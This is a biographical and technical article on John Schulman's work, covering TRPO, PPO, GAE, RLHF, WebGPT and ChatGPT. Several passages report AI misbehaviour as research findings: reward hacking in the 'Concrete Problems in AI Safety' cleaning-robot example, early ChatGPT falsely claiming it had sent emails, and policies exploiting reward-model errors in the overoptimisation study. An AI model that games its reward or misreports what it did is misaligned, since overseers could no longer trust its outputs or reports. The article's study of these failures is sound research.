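# John Schulman: his career and main works at Berkeley, OpenAI, Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab

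## How did a physics student become a reinforcement learning researcher?

John Schulman is an American artificial intelligence researcher known for the training algorithms trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and its simpler successor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), and for leading the team that built ChatGPT. He earned a physics degree from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 2010 and a PhD in computer science from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. During his PhD, in December 2015, he co-founded the AI company OpenAI. He left for its rival Anthropic in August 2024, then left Anthropic in February 2025 for Thinking Machines Lab, a startup led by Mira Murati, where he is chief scientist. In September 2026 the podcaster Patel interviewed him with two other researchers from what Patel called "openish" companies, in *AI researchers debate how close we are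 to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026).

### Basic terms

Most of Schulman's work is in reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by trial and error so that actions followed by higher reward become more likely. The reward is a number that the designer assigns to what happens, such as a simulated walking robot's forward speed at each instant minus a small penalty for effort. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

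Raw reward is a poor guide to which actions were good, since some situations yield high reward whatever the robot does. A more useful quantity is the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than the policy's average result from the same situation. A policy gradient method shifts the policy's parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) in the direction estimated to raise expected reward. In effect, this makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If a policy used to pick left and right equally often and now picks left 60% of the time, the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one is about 0.02.

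A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Pre-training teaches it to do this using a very large body of text, and post-training then turns it into an assistant or agent. Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. These terms matter for Schulman's later career, but at Berkeley he worked on robots, most of them simulated.

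### From physics to Abbeel's lab

The American Institute of Physics notice *U.S. Physics Olympiad Team Honored* (2005) lists Schulman among the 24 high-school students on that year's US Physics Team. About 200 students had taken the final screening exam. Schulman was not among the five team members who went on to the international competition in Salamanca.

Schulman told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley in a 2023 interview that he chose physics at Caltech because he wanted to understand the universe and admired physicists like Einstein. He did a couple of summer research projects in physics, but they did not interest him, and neuroscience seemed more exciting. AI also interested him, but he did not see a path in it that he wanted to follow as much, so he came to Berkeley as a neuroscience PhD student.

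The neuroscience programme had him rotate through several laboratories for short stays. His last was with Pieter Abbeel, a roboticist whose projects included helicopter control and a robot that folded towels. Schulman felt he was spending all his time on that work and asked to switch to the department of electrical engineering and computer sciences.

Abbeel's group worked on surgical robots and personal robots, and Schulman's early project on tying knots drew on both lines of research. He later told Manke that the motive was suturing. The lab had no surgical robot, so he used the PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms and sensors in its head. His page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *John Schulman*, lists a paper on grasping in 2011 and several in 2013 on tracking deformable objects, learning from demonstrations and a simplified suturing task. The demonstration and suturing papers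 used non-rigid registration, which finds a smooth warp that maps one scene onto another. A person shows the robot a motion once. When the rope or tissue later lies differently, the software computes the warp from the old layout to the new one and applies it to the recorded arm motion.

His other main robotics topic was trajectory optimization, the problem of finding a good, collision-free path for a robot arm. The problem has many local optima where a solver can get stuck. Schulman, Abbeel and their co-authors used sequential convex optimization. They replaced the hard problem with an easier one that is accurate near the current path, solved the easier problem, moved the path, and repeated. TRPO works in much the same way, but it updates a policy instead of a path.

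The robots worked in demonstrations, but Schulman came to doubt that the methods would go further, because the group had to do "so much engineering for each specific demo". Around then deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, was getting strong results in computer vision. He wondered how to bring it to robotics and settled on RL. He recalled this in 2023, but he had given a similar account much nearer the time in his thesis, *Optimizing Expectations* (Schulman, 2016). He wrote there that the work began with a realisation that breakthroughs like those in vision and speech were "possible (and inevitable)" in RL, and would come to dominate the special-purpose methods then common in robotics. This view was unusual in 2013, when RL textbooks gave little space to neural networks and most conference papers dealt with theory or toy problems. Interest grew rapidly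 after Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues showed that year that a network could learn to play Atari games from screen images.

### Trust region policy optimization

Policy gradient methods were old and had a poor reputation. They needed a lot of data, and it was hard to find a step size that worked for a whole training run.

Step size matters more in RL than in most machine learning because the policy gathers its own training data. If too large an update makes a half-trained walking robot topple at its first stride, its next batch of experience will consist of falls, which contain little information about walking, and the run may not recover. Large updates also make the policy's performance harder to estimate. Advantages are measured in the situations the old policy reaches, and a changed policy reaches different ones, so the estimate grows less accurate the further the policy moves. The gradient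 gives a direction in which a small enough step will help, but not how small the step must be.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, answered this by limiting how far each update may change the policy's behaviour. The co-authors were Sergey Levine, Philipp Moritz, Michael Jordan and Abbeel. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the situations, actions and rewards.
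2. Estimate the advantage of each recorded action.
3. Search for new parameters that maximise the average of (new probability of the action ÷ old probability of the action) × advantage.
4. Accept only parameters that keep the KL divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over the recorded situations, below a fixed limit.

If an action had probability 0.20 and an advantage of +2, raising its probability to 0.22 makes the ratio 1.1 and increases its contribution to the average from 2 to 2.2. Without a limit, the search would keep raising the probabilities of such actions towards 1 based on a few lucky samples. The limit in the robot experiments was 0.01. For a policy that chooses evenly between two actions, this lets the probabilities shift to roughly 57% and 43%.

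The rule rests on a theorem that a new policy's true performance is at least its estimated performance minus C times the largest KL divergence in any situation. C = 4εγ/(1−γ)², where ε is the size of the largest advantage and γ, the discount factor, is a number just under 1 that gives later rewards less weight. An algorithm that maximised this lower bound at every update could never make the policy worse. But with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600, and a penalty that large allows only tiny steps. So Schulman and colleagues turned the penalty into a hard limit, replaced the largest divergence with the average, and ignored errors in the estimated advantages. Because the guarantee covers the idealised algorithm, they claimed only that the practical one "tends to" improve steadily.

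"Trust Region Policy Optimization" acknowledges precedents for much of this. Sham Kakade and John Langford had proved a similar bound in 2002, but only for policies made by blending an old policy with a new one. The TRPO theorem extends it to stochastic policies in general. Kakade's natural policy gradient already stepped in essentially the same direction as TRPO, but the user set a step size by hand instead of a fixed limit on KL divergence.

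This difference seemed to matter in experiments. In a physics simulator, TRPO trained general-purpose networks, with nothing about balance or stepping built in, to control a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. It solved all three tasks, as well as the classic problem of balancing a pole on a cart. The natural gradient did well on the two easier problems, the pole and the swimmer, but never produced a hopping or walking gait that moved forward, even though the team tried a range of step sizes and kept the best.

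The results on Atari games were more mixed. The team tested two variants. "Single path" learns from ordinary runs of the game, while "vine" returns to saved points and tries several actions from each, which is practical only in simulation. The team compared them with deep Q-learning, the method of Mnih and colleagues, and with UCC-I, which Xiaoxiao Guo and colleagues had trained using a search through possible moves.

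| Game | Human expert | Deep Q-learning | UCC-I | TRPO, single path | TRPO, vine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 7,456 | 4,092 | 5,702 | 1,425.2 | 859.5 |
| Breakout | 31.0 | 168.0 | 380 | 10.8 | 34.2 |
| Enduro | 368 | 470 | 741 | 534.6 | 430.8 |
| Pong | −3.0 | 20.0 | 21 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| Q\*bert | 18,900 | 1,952 | 20,025 | 1,973.5 | 7,732.5 |
| Seaquest | 28,010 | 1,705 | 2,995 | 1,908.6 | 788.4 |
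| Space Invaders | 3,690 | 581 | 692 | 568.4 | 450.2 |

Single-path TRPO beat deep Q-learning on four of the seven games, sometimes narrowly, and UCC-I beat both TRPO variants on all seven. Each TRPO score comes from one training run, and results varied considerably between runs. The case for TRPO here was that it was general. The same method that trained a simulated robot to walk also reached reasonable scores on games played from raw images.

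In a 2016 benchmark of continuous control tasks, led by Yan Duan, TRPO performed best overall of the algorithms compared, though Schulman and Abbeel co-wrote the study. On the podcast The Thesis Review, Schulman discussed how TRPO later evolved into PPO. Researchers have since applied trust regions to language models, as in *TROLL* (2025).

### Generalized advantage estimation

TRPO determines how far to move the policy, but it also requires an estimate of how good each action was. The first version used the total of the discounted rewards that followed the action. That total is very noisy because it depends on every later action and on luck, as well as on the action being evaluated.

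Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, took up this problem with the same five authors. They trained a second network, the value function V, to predict the discounted reward still to come from a given situation s. After each step one can compare its predictions before and after:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The reward just received, plus the discounted prediction for the new situation, minus the prediction for the old one, gives the one-step error δ. A positive δ means that things went better than predicted. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up this error and the later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ at each step:

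Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The new parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. Consider an episode of three steps with rewards of 0, 1 and 5, where a barely trained value function predicts 3 in every situation until the episode ends, when the value is 0. Let γ be 0.9. The errors are:

- δ₀ = 0 + 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3
- δ₁ = 1 + 0.9 × 3 − 3 = 0.7
- δ₂ = 5 + 0 − 3 = 2

With λ = 0, only the first error counts, and the opening action gets an advantage of −0.3. With λ = 1, the advantage is −0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.81 × 2 = 1.95, which equals the episode's discounted reward (4.95) minus the prediction (3). With λ = 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.45 and 0.2025, and the advantage is 0.42. Training therefore makes this action less likely with λ = 0 and more likely with λ = 0.5 or λ = 1.

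With λ = 0, the estimate relies completely on the value function. It has little noise, but any error in the predictions becomes a bias, and here the predictions missed the large reward at the end. Setting λ = 1 removes that bias but brings back the noise, since the final reward of 5 may have nothing to do with the first action. Bias is the worse problem because more data averages out noise, while a biased estimate can lead to a bad policy no matter how much data there is. Lowering the discount γ also reduces noise, but it adds bias even when the value function is perfect, whereas lowering λ adds bias only to the extent that the value function is wrong. Schulman and colleagues thought this was probably why the best λ in their tests was well below the best γ.

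They combined GAE with TRPO and put a similar limit on each update of the value function. They tested this mainly on a simulated three-dimensional biped with 10 powered joints, rewarded mostly for forward speed. Values of γ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99 worked best. After 1,000 updates, the biped ran with a fast, stable gait. Training covered 5.8 days of simulated time and took about two hours on a 16-core machine. They used the same method to train a four-legged robot to run and the biped to stand up from lying on its back, although in the standing task λ = 0.96 did about as well as λ = 1.

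The GAE paper cites earlier publications of its formula by Kimura and Kobayashi in 1998 and Wawrzyński in 2009. It added a more general analysis and evidence that the estimator, paired with TRPO, could train neural networks on control problems that general-purpose RL had failed to solve.

### The thesis

A third paper grew out of discussions with Abbeel and two researchers at the AI lab DeepMind, Nicolas Heess and Theophane Weber. Schulman interned at DeepMind in the spring of 2015, supervised by David Silver. Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the final loss. This method requires every step of the calculation to be smooth and free of randomness, but policies and many probabilistic models make random draws all the time.

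*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gave a general recipe for such cases. The researcher represents the calculation as a graph of inputs, fixed functions and random draws, multiplies the logarithm of each draw's probability by the sum of the costs that draw influences, and adds these products to the costs themselves. Ordinary backpropagation on this "surrogate loss" gives an estimate of the true gradient that is correct on average. The policy gradient is the special case in which the draws are actions and the costs are rewards with the sign reversed. The recipe also yields gradient formulas that other researchers had worked out one at a time, for models with hidden variables or for networks that make discrete choices about where to direct attention.

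This idea unifies the 2016 thesis and gives it its title. In this view, RL is one case of a wider problem, which is how to adjust parameters to raise the average of some quantity that depends on chance. TRPO makes each adjustment safer, GAE reduces the noise in the estimate it is based on, and the graphs show where else such methods might apply. Abbeel chaired the committee, which also included Jordan, Stuart Russell and Joan Bruna.

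Schulman acknowledged that policy gradient methods often settled on mediocre policies, as he had seen many times in his own experiments, and that RL in general struggled with any behaviour that took more than 100 to 1,000 steps. He also thought the methods assigned credit crudely, even with a value function. For example, nothing a tennis player does after the racket hits the ball affects where the serve lands, but no RL algorithm in the thesis could infer this.

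## What did he do in OpenAI's first five years?

OpenAI (2015) announced its founding on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company that would not need to make a financial return. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever was research director and Greg Brockman was chief technology officer. The other founding members were Schulman, Trevor Blackwell, Vicki Cheung, Andrej Karpathy, Durk Kingma, Pamela Vagata and Wojciech Zaremba. Schulman's supervisor, Abbeel, and his TRPO co-author Levine were advisers. Funders committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years.

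Schulman had not yet finished his PhD when he joined OpenAI. He told Manke that he joined because it was ambitious and was already thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that can match or exceed human abilities in basically every area. He said that talking about AGI "seemed crazy" then, but he thought it was reasonable to start and wanted to be somewhere that allowed it.

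In a December 2025 interview with Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, Schulman compared the early OpenAI to an academic group. Before OpenAI took on bigger projects, according to a summary on the site TeamDay, people worked in groups of one to three on whatever suited their own taste, and usually produced a paper or a blog post.

### Gym, Universe and a safety paper

Schulman wrote OpenAI Gym (2016) with Brockman, Cheung, Zaremba and three others. Gym gave simulated robots, Atari games and simpler control problems a single interface. A learning program submits an action and gets back an observation, a reward and a signal indicating whether the episode has ended. This let researchers run one algorithm on many tasks without rewriting it, and compare their results with other labs' scores.

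Universe, released in December 2016, extended the idea to almost any software that a person can operate. The agent saw the pixels on a screen and sent back keystrokes and mouse movements. OpenAI hoped to produce a general agent by training on a large collection of video games and web tasks together. The project failed. In TeamDay's profile, Schulman recalls that the system was unwieldy and the models did not generalise, but he still considers the idea deeply correct and perhaps a decade too early.

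Later developments make this plausible. An agent that starts with random parameters has to learn from reward alone what a button is or what a line of text means. A pre-trained language model has much of that knowledge before its first task. Developers now routinely train such models on large collections of environments.

Schulman also co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and Dan Mané. The paper described five problems that could lead a learning system to cause accidents, and proposed experiments on each. In its running example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because its reward doesn't account for vases (a side effect), or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). The other three problems were supervising a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or effort, exploring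 safely, and coping with situations unlike those in training.

### Proximal policy optimization

TRPO worked, but its limit on KL divergence made each update complicated to compute. The method uses a linear approximation of the objective and a quadratic approximation of the limit, then finds the update with the conjugate gradient algorithm. TRPO was also incompatible with some common network designs, such as a single network that serves as both policy and value function.

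Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted TRPO's reliability without the constrained step. The co-authors were Filip Wolski, Prafulla Dhariwal, Alec Radford and Oleg Klimov, all at OpenAI. Let r be TRPO's ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and A the action's estimated advantage. PPO drops the limit and, instead of the average of r × A, maximises the average of

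min(r A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

The clip function leaves r alone inside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε and otherwise moves it to the nearer end. With ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. Every update starts with r = 1 for all actions, and four things can happen once r has left the range:

| r | A | r A | Clipped r × A | Minimum | What the gradient does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Nothing |
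| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Lowers the action's probability |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Raises the action's probability |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | Nothing |

In the first row, the action was good and is already 1.5 times as likely as before. The minimum is the clipped value, 1.2, which doesn't change if r rises further, so the gradient no longer pushes the probability up. In the second row, the action was bad, yet it has become more likely. This can happen because all actions share the network's parameters, so a step that makes one action more likely may also raise the probability of another. Here the minimum is the unclipped value, −1.5, which still depends on r, so the gradient pushes the probability back down. If the objective used only the clipped value, it would stay flat at −1.2 and the mistake would not be corrected.

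Since the brake is part of the objective, ordinary gradient steps are enough. One round of PPO goes as follows:

1. Run several copies of the current policy in parallel for a fixed number of steps.
2. Estimate the advantages, for example with GAE.
3. Go through the batch several times in small random portions, taking a gradient step on the clipped objective for each.
4. Discard the batch and start again with the new policy.

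Much of the saving in data comes from the third step. A plain policy gradient method uses each batch for one step, because repeated steps on the same data often lead to destructively large updates. Changing such a program to use PPO takes only a few lines of code. The tradeoff is that PPO does not strictly limit how far the policy can change. Clipping removes the gain from moving an action's probability ratio outside the range, but the gradients from other actions can still push it out, and there is no fixed bound on the KL divergence.

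The first experiment compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks from Gym, with three runs of a million steps on each. Schulman and colleagues scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than random, mainly because of a very low score on one task, a running "half cheetah". They also tested penalties proportional to the KL divergence. The best fixed penalty scored 0.72, and the best adaptive one, which doubles or halves in strength when the divergence strays from a target, scored 0.74. Clipping with ε = 0.3 scored only 0.70, so the choice between clipping and a penalty mattered far less than using one of them.

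PPO also beat TRPO and several other methods on almost all of the seven tasks. On 49 Atari games, it was compared with A2C, a simpler policy gradient method, and ACER, which is more complicated than PPO and reuses old experience. Ranked by average reward over the whole of training, which favours fast learners, PPO did best on 30 games, ACER on 18 and A2C on one. Ranked by average reward over the last 100 episodes, which reflects performance at the end of training, ACER did best on 28, PPO on 19 and A2C on one, with one tie.

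It is also unclear how much of PPO's gain over TRPO came from clipping. In "Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients" (2020), Logan Engstrom and colleagues found that most of the gain came from details of the code, such as how it scales rewards.

Buteau notes in *Lessons from John Schulman* that OpenAI made PPO its default RL algorithm. PPO's most visible success before language models was OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that played the video game Dota 2. They learned by playing against copies of themselves, using a greatly scaled-up PPO, and in April 2019 they beat the reigning world champions. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each network makes about 20,000 decisions in that time. Schulman had written in his thesis that RL struggled beyond 100 to 1,000 steps. According to the site Summify, Brockman later said he was surprised by the long-term planning that emerged.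 OpenAI also used PPO to train a robot hand and, later, its language models.

### GRPO and the KL note

The main departure from PPO came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipped objective but drops the value function, or critic. For a language model, the critic is typically a second network about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because the critic must make a prediction at every token, while the reward usually comes only at the last one.

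GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question (64 in DeepSeek's experiments). Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in a group of four is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, every token of the right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and every token of the wrong ones gets about −0.58. Training a 7-billion-parameter model this way raised its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. DeepSeek then used GRPO to train the reasoning model it described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

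GRPO also uses a formula from Schulman. Its objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, measured by KL divergence. Calculating the divergence exactly would require summing over every possible text, so the program estimates it from the tokens the model produced. "DeepSeekMath" credits its estimator to "Schulman, 2020", and the formula is the one called k3 in Schulman's March 2020 blog post, *Approximating KL Divergence*.

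Let u be the reference model's probability for a token divided by the trained model's. The obvious estimator, k1, is −log u. It is right on average but noisy, and it is often negative even though a KL divergence never is. Schulman's trick was to add u − 1, which averages zero and tends to cancel the noise:

k3 = (u − 1) − log u

Because log u is never larger than u − 1, k3 is never negative. Suppose the trained model picks between two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the reference model gives each 50%. The true divergence is 0.020. For a single sample, k1 is either 0.18 or −0.22, and k3 is either 0.016 or 0.027. Over many samples, both average 0.020. In Schulman's test on two nearby bell curves, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true divergence and that of k3 was 1.42 times.

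Schulman's note was about measuring the divergence, often just to monitor a training run, whereas GRPO differentiates the estimate. Changing the model changes both the value of the formula and which tokens the model produces, and differentiating the formula alone misses the second effect. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Comedy of Estimators* that GRPO's use of k3 therefore gives a biased gradient. They then trained two language models on mathematics problems, placing k1 or k3 either in the reward or where GRPO puts its estimate. Training was stable with GRPO's arrangement, but it collapsed when k3 was subtracted from the reward and became unstable when k1 was used in GRPO's position. Using k1 in the reward, the only arrangement with an unbiased gradient, produced better models.

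### Will value functions come back?

The ratio and the clip have remained useful for longer than the critic. According to Backlist's *John Schulman on PPO's second wave in the LLM era*, Schulman has said they turned out to be useful for language models for reasons nobody foresaw in 2017. One is numerical error, since the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Another is asynchronous training, in which an answer may come from a version of the model that is several updates old. The ratio corrects for these mismatches, and the clip limits the damage from large ones.

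In the Cursor interview, Schulman discussed why value functions had become unpopular, as daily.dev's *John Schulman on dead ends, scaling RL, and building research institutions* notes. He expected them to return as models take on longer tasks, where GRPO's crude assignment of credit does more harm. If a model reasons correctly for an hour and then makes a mistake, GRPO penalises every token equally, as *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) points out, whereas a good critic could find the step where it went wrong. Large groups also cause delays, because training has to wait for the slowest answer. *Le Critique* (2026) raises this objection and proposes a stronger critic that sees information hidden from the policy, such as a reference solution.

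The best evidence for his forecast is *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), which compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally led when each update used a small batch of data, and GRPO caught up or overtook it with larger batches. On longer and more complex tasks, GRPO needed larger batches to catch up, so a critic should save the most data where tasks are long.

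But critics are also least accurate on long tasks. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) tested PPO's critic on simulated household and shopping tasks. Far from the end of a task, the critic was little better than chance at telling which of two actions was better. The way developers train the critic may partly explain this. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) argues that updates to the policy caused the instability that led developers to drop critics, and finds that the instability lessens when those updates are small and have little noise.

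Some developers have already gone back to PPO for long tasks. *T1* (2026) describes an agent that works in the command line, trained by PPO with a full-size critic. Before the main run, the developers train the critic and the policy together for one pass through a dataset and keep only the critic. In the main run, they set the clipping parameter ε to 0.2, the value that scored best in the 2017 PPO paper.

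## What was his part in ChatGPT?

When OpenAI built its language model GPT-2 in 2019, Schulman already thought that scaling up pre-training was a good idea, but he didn't expect it to revolutionise everything. GPT-3 changed his mind a year later. It had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. After it, he moved his own work and his team's to language models, as he told Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* in May 2024.

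GPT-3 contained a lot of knowledge but was awkward to use. It continued whatever text it received, so it might follow a question with an answer, a joke or a list of further questions. Users got better results by writing elaborate prompts with several worked examples. In 2022, Schulman told Chauhan, host of the podcast TalkRL, that he saw this as a problem for RL. Nobody can write a reward function for good answers to arbitrary questions, so people have to judge what the model did.

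Schulman did not invent the method for doing that, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In his interview with Manke, he credited a 2017 paper, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", whose first author, Paul Christiano, had just joined OpenAI's safety team. The team wanted to align models with human preferences, and tested the idea on Atari games and simulated robots before using it to train language models to summarise text. Schulman "decided to jump on the bandwagon" around the time GPT-3 finished training.

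### RLHF and InstructGPT

OpenAI's first broad application of RLHF was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors as labellers and trained the model in three steps:

1. **Demonstrations.** Labellers wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts, some from labellers and some from OpenAI's customers.
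2. **A reward model.** For each of another 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score that predicts these preferences.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model from step 1 answered 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and PPO made high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model learns from pairs of answers, and one ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the answer the labeller preferred, r₂ is the score of the other, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31, and training moves them towards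 the right order.

The reward in step 3 also includes a penalty. For a prompt x and an answer y, it is

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π is the policy in training and π₀ is the model from step 1. Suppose training has made an answer 100 times as probable as it was after step 1. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.46. The logarithm is k1, the simplest estimator of KL divergence in Schulman's 2020 note. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text that the labellers compared, where the reward model's scores are most reliable.

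Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

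Most of the test prompts came from people already using early InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to "human values" in general. Labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

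Schulman is one of the paper's 20 authors but not one of its nine primary authors. He told Chauhan that he "wasn't a core contributor" and had mostly helped with the RL infrastructure and some training details.

### WebGPT

He had a much larger part in WebGPT, which answered questions by browsing the web. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) states that Reiichiro Nakano, Jacob Hilton, Suchir Balaji and Schulman jointly led the project, wrote the code and ran the experiments. It credits Christiano and Beth Barnes with suggesting the project. Schulman told Chauhan that the team built WebGPT because GPT-3 was unreliable on facts, and because language models could read a page's text instead of its pixels, which made it feasible to return to OpenAI's early work on web-browsing agents.

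At each step, WebGPT received a written summary of its situation, including the question and the text on screen, and replied with a command to run a Bing search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. After at most 100 actions, it wrote an answer that cited the passages it had quoted. The citations were mainly for the labellers, who had to judge answers on science, history and current events without knowing those subjects. Comparing two answers could take half an hour and produced ratings on several criteria. To Schulman's frustration, the extra ratings barely helped, so training used only the final verdict on which answer was better.

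The team collected about 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The team's best system generated 64 answers with a model trained only to imitate the demonstrations, then picked the one the reward model scored highest, without using PPO. Judges preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Compared with imitation alone, PPO won 58% of comparisons and picking the best of 64 won 68%. Combining the two added little. Nakano and colleagues suspected that PPO was more prone to exploiting errors in the reward model.

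### The chat assistant

The team decided that WebGPT's successor should hold a conversation, so that users could ask follow-up questions and the model could reply with one when needed. Google already had the chatbots Meena and LaMDA, but Schulman thought of them as entertainment built around personas, and he wanted something that could do work. His team built its assistant on GPT-3.5, which finished training in early 2022, and soon found that it was good at helping with code. It could also browse the web, but the team played this down because the model already contained so much knowledge.

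Chat also proved easier to specify. The instruction-following models had to complete a text in a nice or helpful way, which Schulman told Patel confused both the model and the people labelling its output. A helpful completion of half an argument, for example, might finish it or correct it. With chat, labellers already had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave, so their data was more consistent, and the model acquired a more coherent personality and a better sense of its own limits.

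Early versions still produced false claims that they could send an email or call an Uber, or that they had done so. The team wrote a small number of example replies, about 30 as Schulman remembered, explaining that the assistant lacked such an ability. Adding these to the rest of the training data was enough to curb the false claims, including claims about abilities that none of the examples mentioned. Schulman took this as evidence that simple methods could do a good deal to reduce blatant hallucination, which many people considered a basic flaw of language models.

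OpenAI did not expect much from the assistant. It had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and the model's first fine-tuned versions came from the instruction-following project, the company's main RL effort at the time. These versions were sometimes amazing and sometimes unhinged, and for a while people "forgot about chat". Schulman's team later combined the data from the chat and instruction-following projects. Meanwhile, 30 or 40 friends and relatives tried the GPT-3.5 assistant. Schulman told Manke that they liked it but no one raved about it.

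OpenAI released the model as ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to a report that Willison (2023) quoted, some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Schulman was also surprised by its popularity. He thought it became popular because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality and made things up slightly less, and because users showed one another what it could do.

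When Patel asked whether someone else could have built ChatGPT, Schulman thought an outsider who could fine-tune GPT-3.5 might have come fairly close. One round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, because it is hard to train a model to fit text that it would not have produced itself. The outsider would have needed RL, or several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers.

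In the December 2025 Cursor interview, Schulman went further, saying that with full hindsight "a few people" could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019, according to TeamDay. He pointed to nanoGPT, a small program for training language models that was written by one person and runs on one machine. nanoGPT is good evidence that the code can be simple, but weaker evidence about cost, since it typically trains models the size of GPT-2 on newer hardware. TeamDay concludes that the main barrier was knowledge and conviction, which fits Schulman's own doubts in 2019.

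### Optimising too hard

A month before ChatGPT's release, Schulman and two colleagues published a study of the main weakness of RLHF. The reward model only approximates what people want, and the policy learns to exploit its mistakes. For instance, labellers tend to favour longer answers, so a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and the policy may then write long answers where short ones would be better. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

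Measuring the effect requires knowing the true quality of a great many answers, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" standard. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and used 90,000 of these to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

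The proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original. For best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers as WebGPT did, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

and for RL it followed

R = d(α − β log d)

α describes how fast the score rises at first, and β how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking the best of 6 answers gives a gold score of 0.74 and the best of 150 gives 1.00, but the best of 22,000 gives only 0.75. The extra searching mostly finds answers that the proxy scores too highly. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

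Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they withstood more optimisation, and the improvement was smooth enough to predict. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but overoptimised no more than a small one, though the team tested only two policy sizes.

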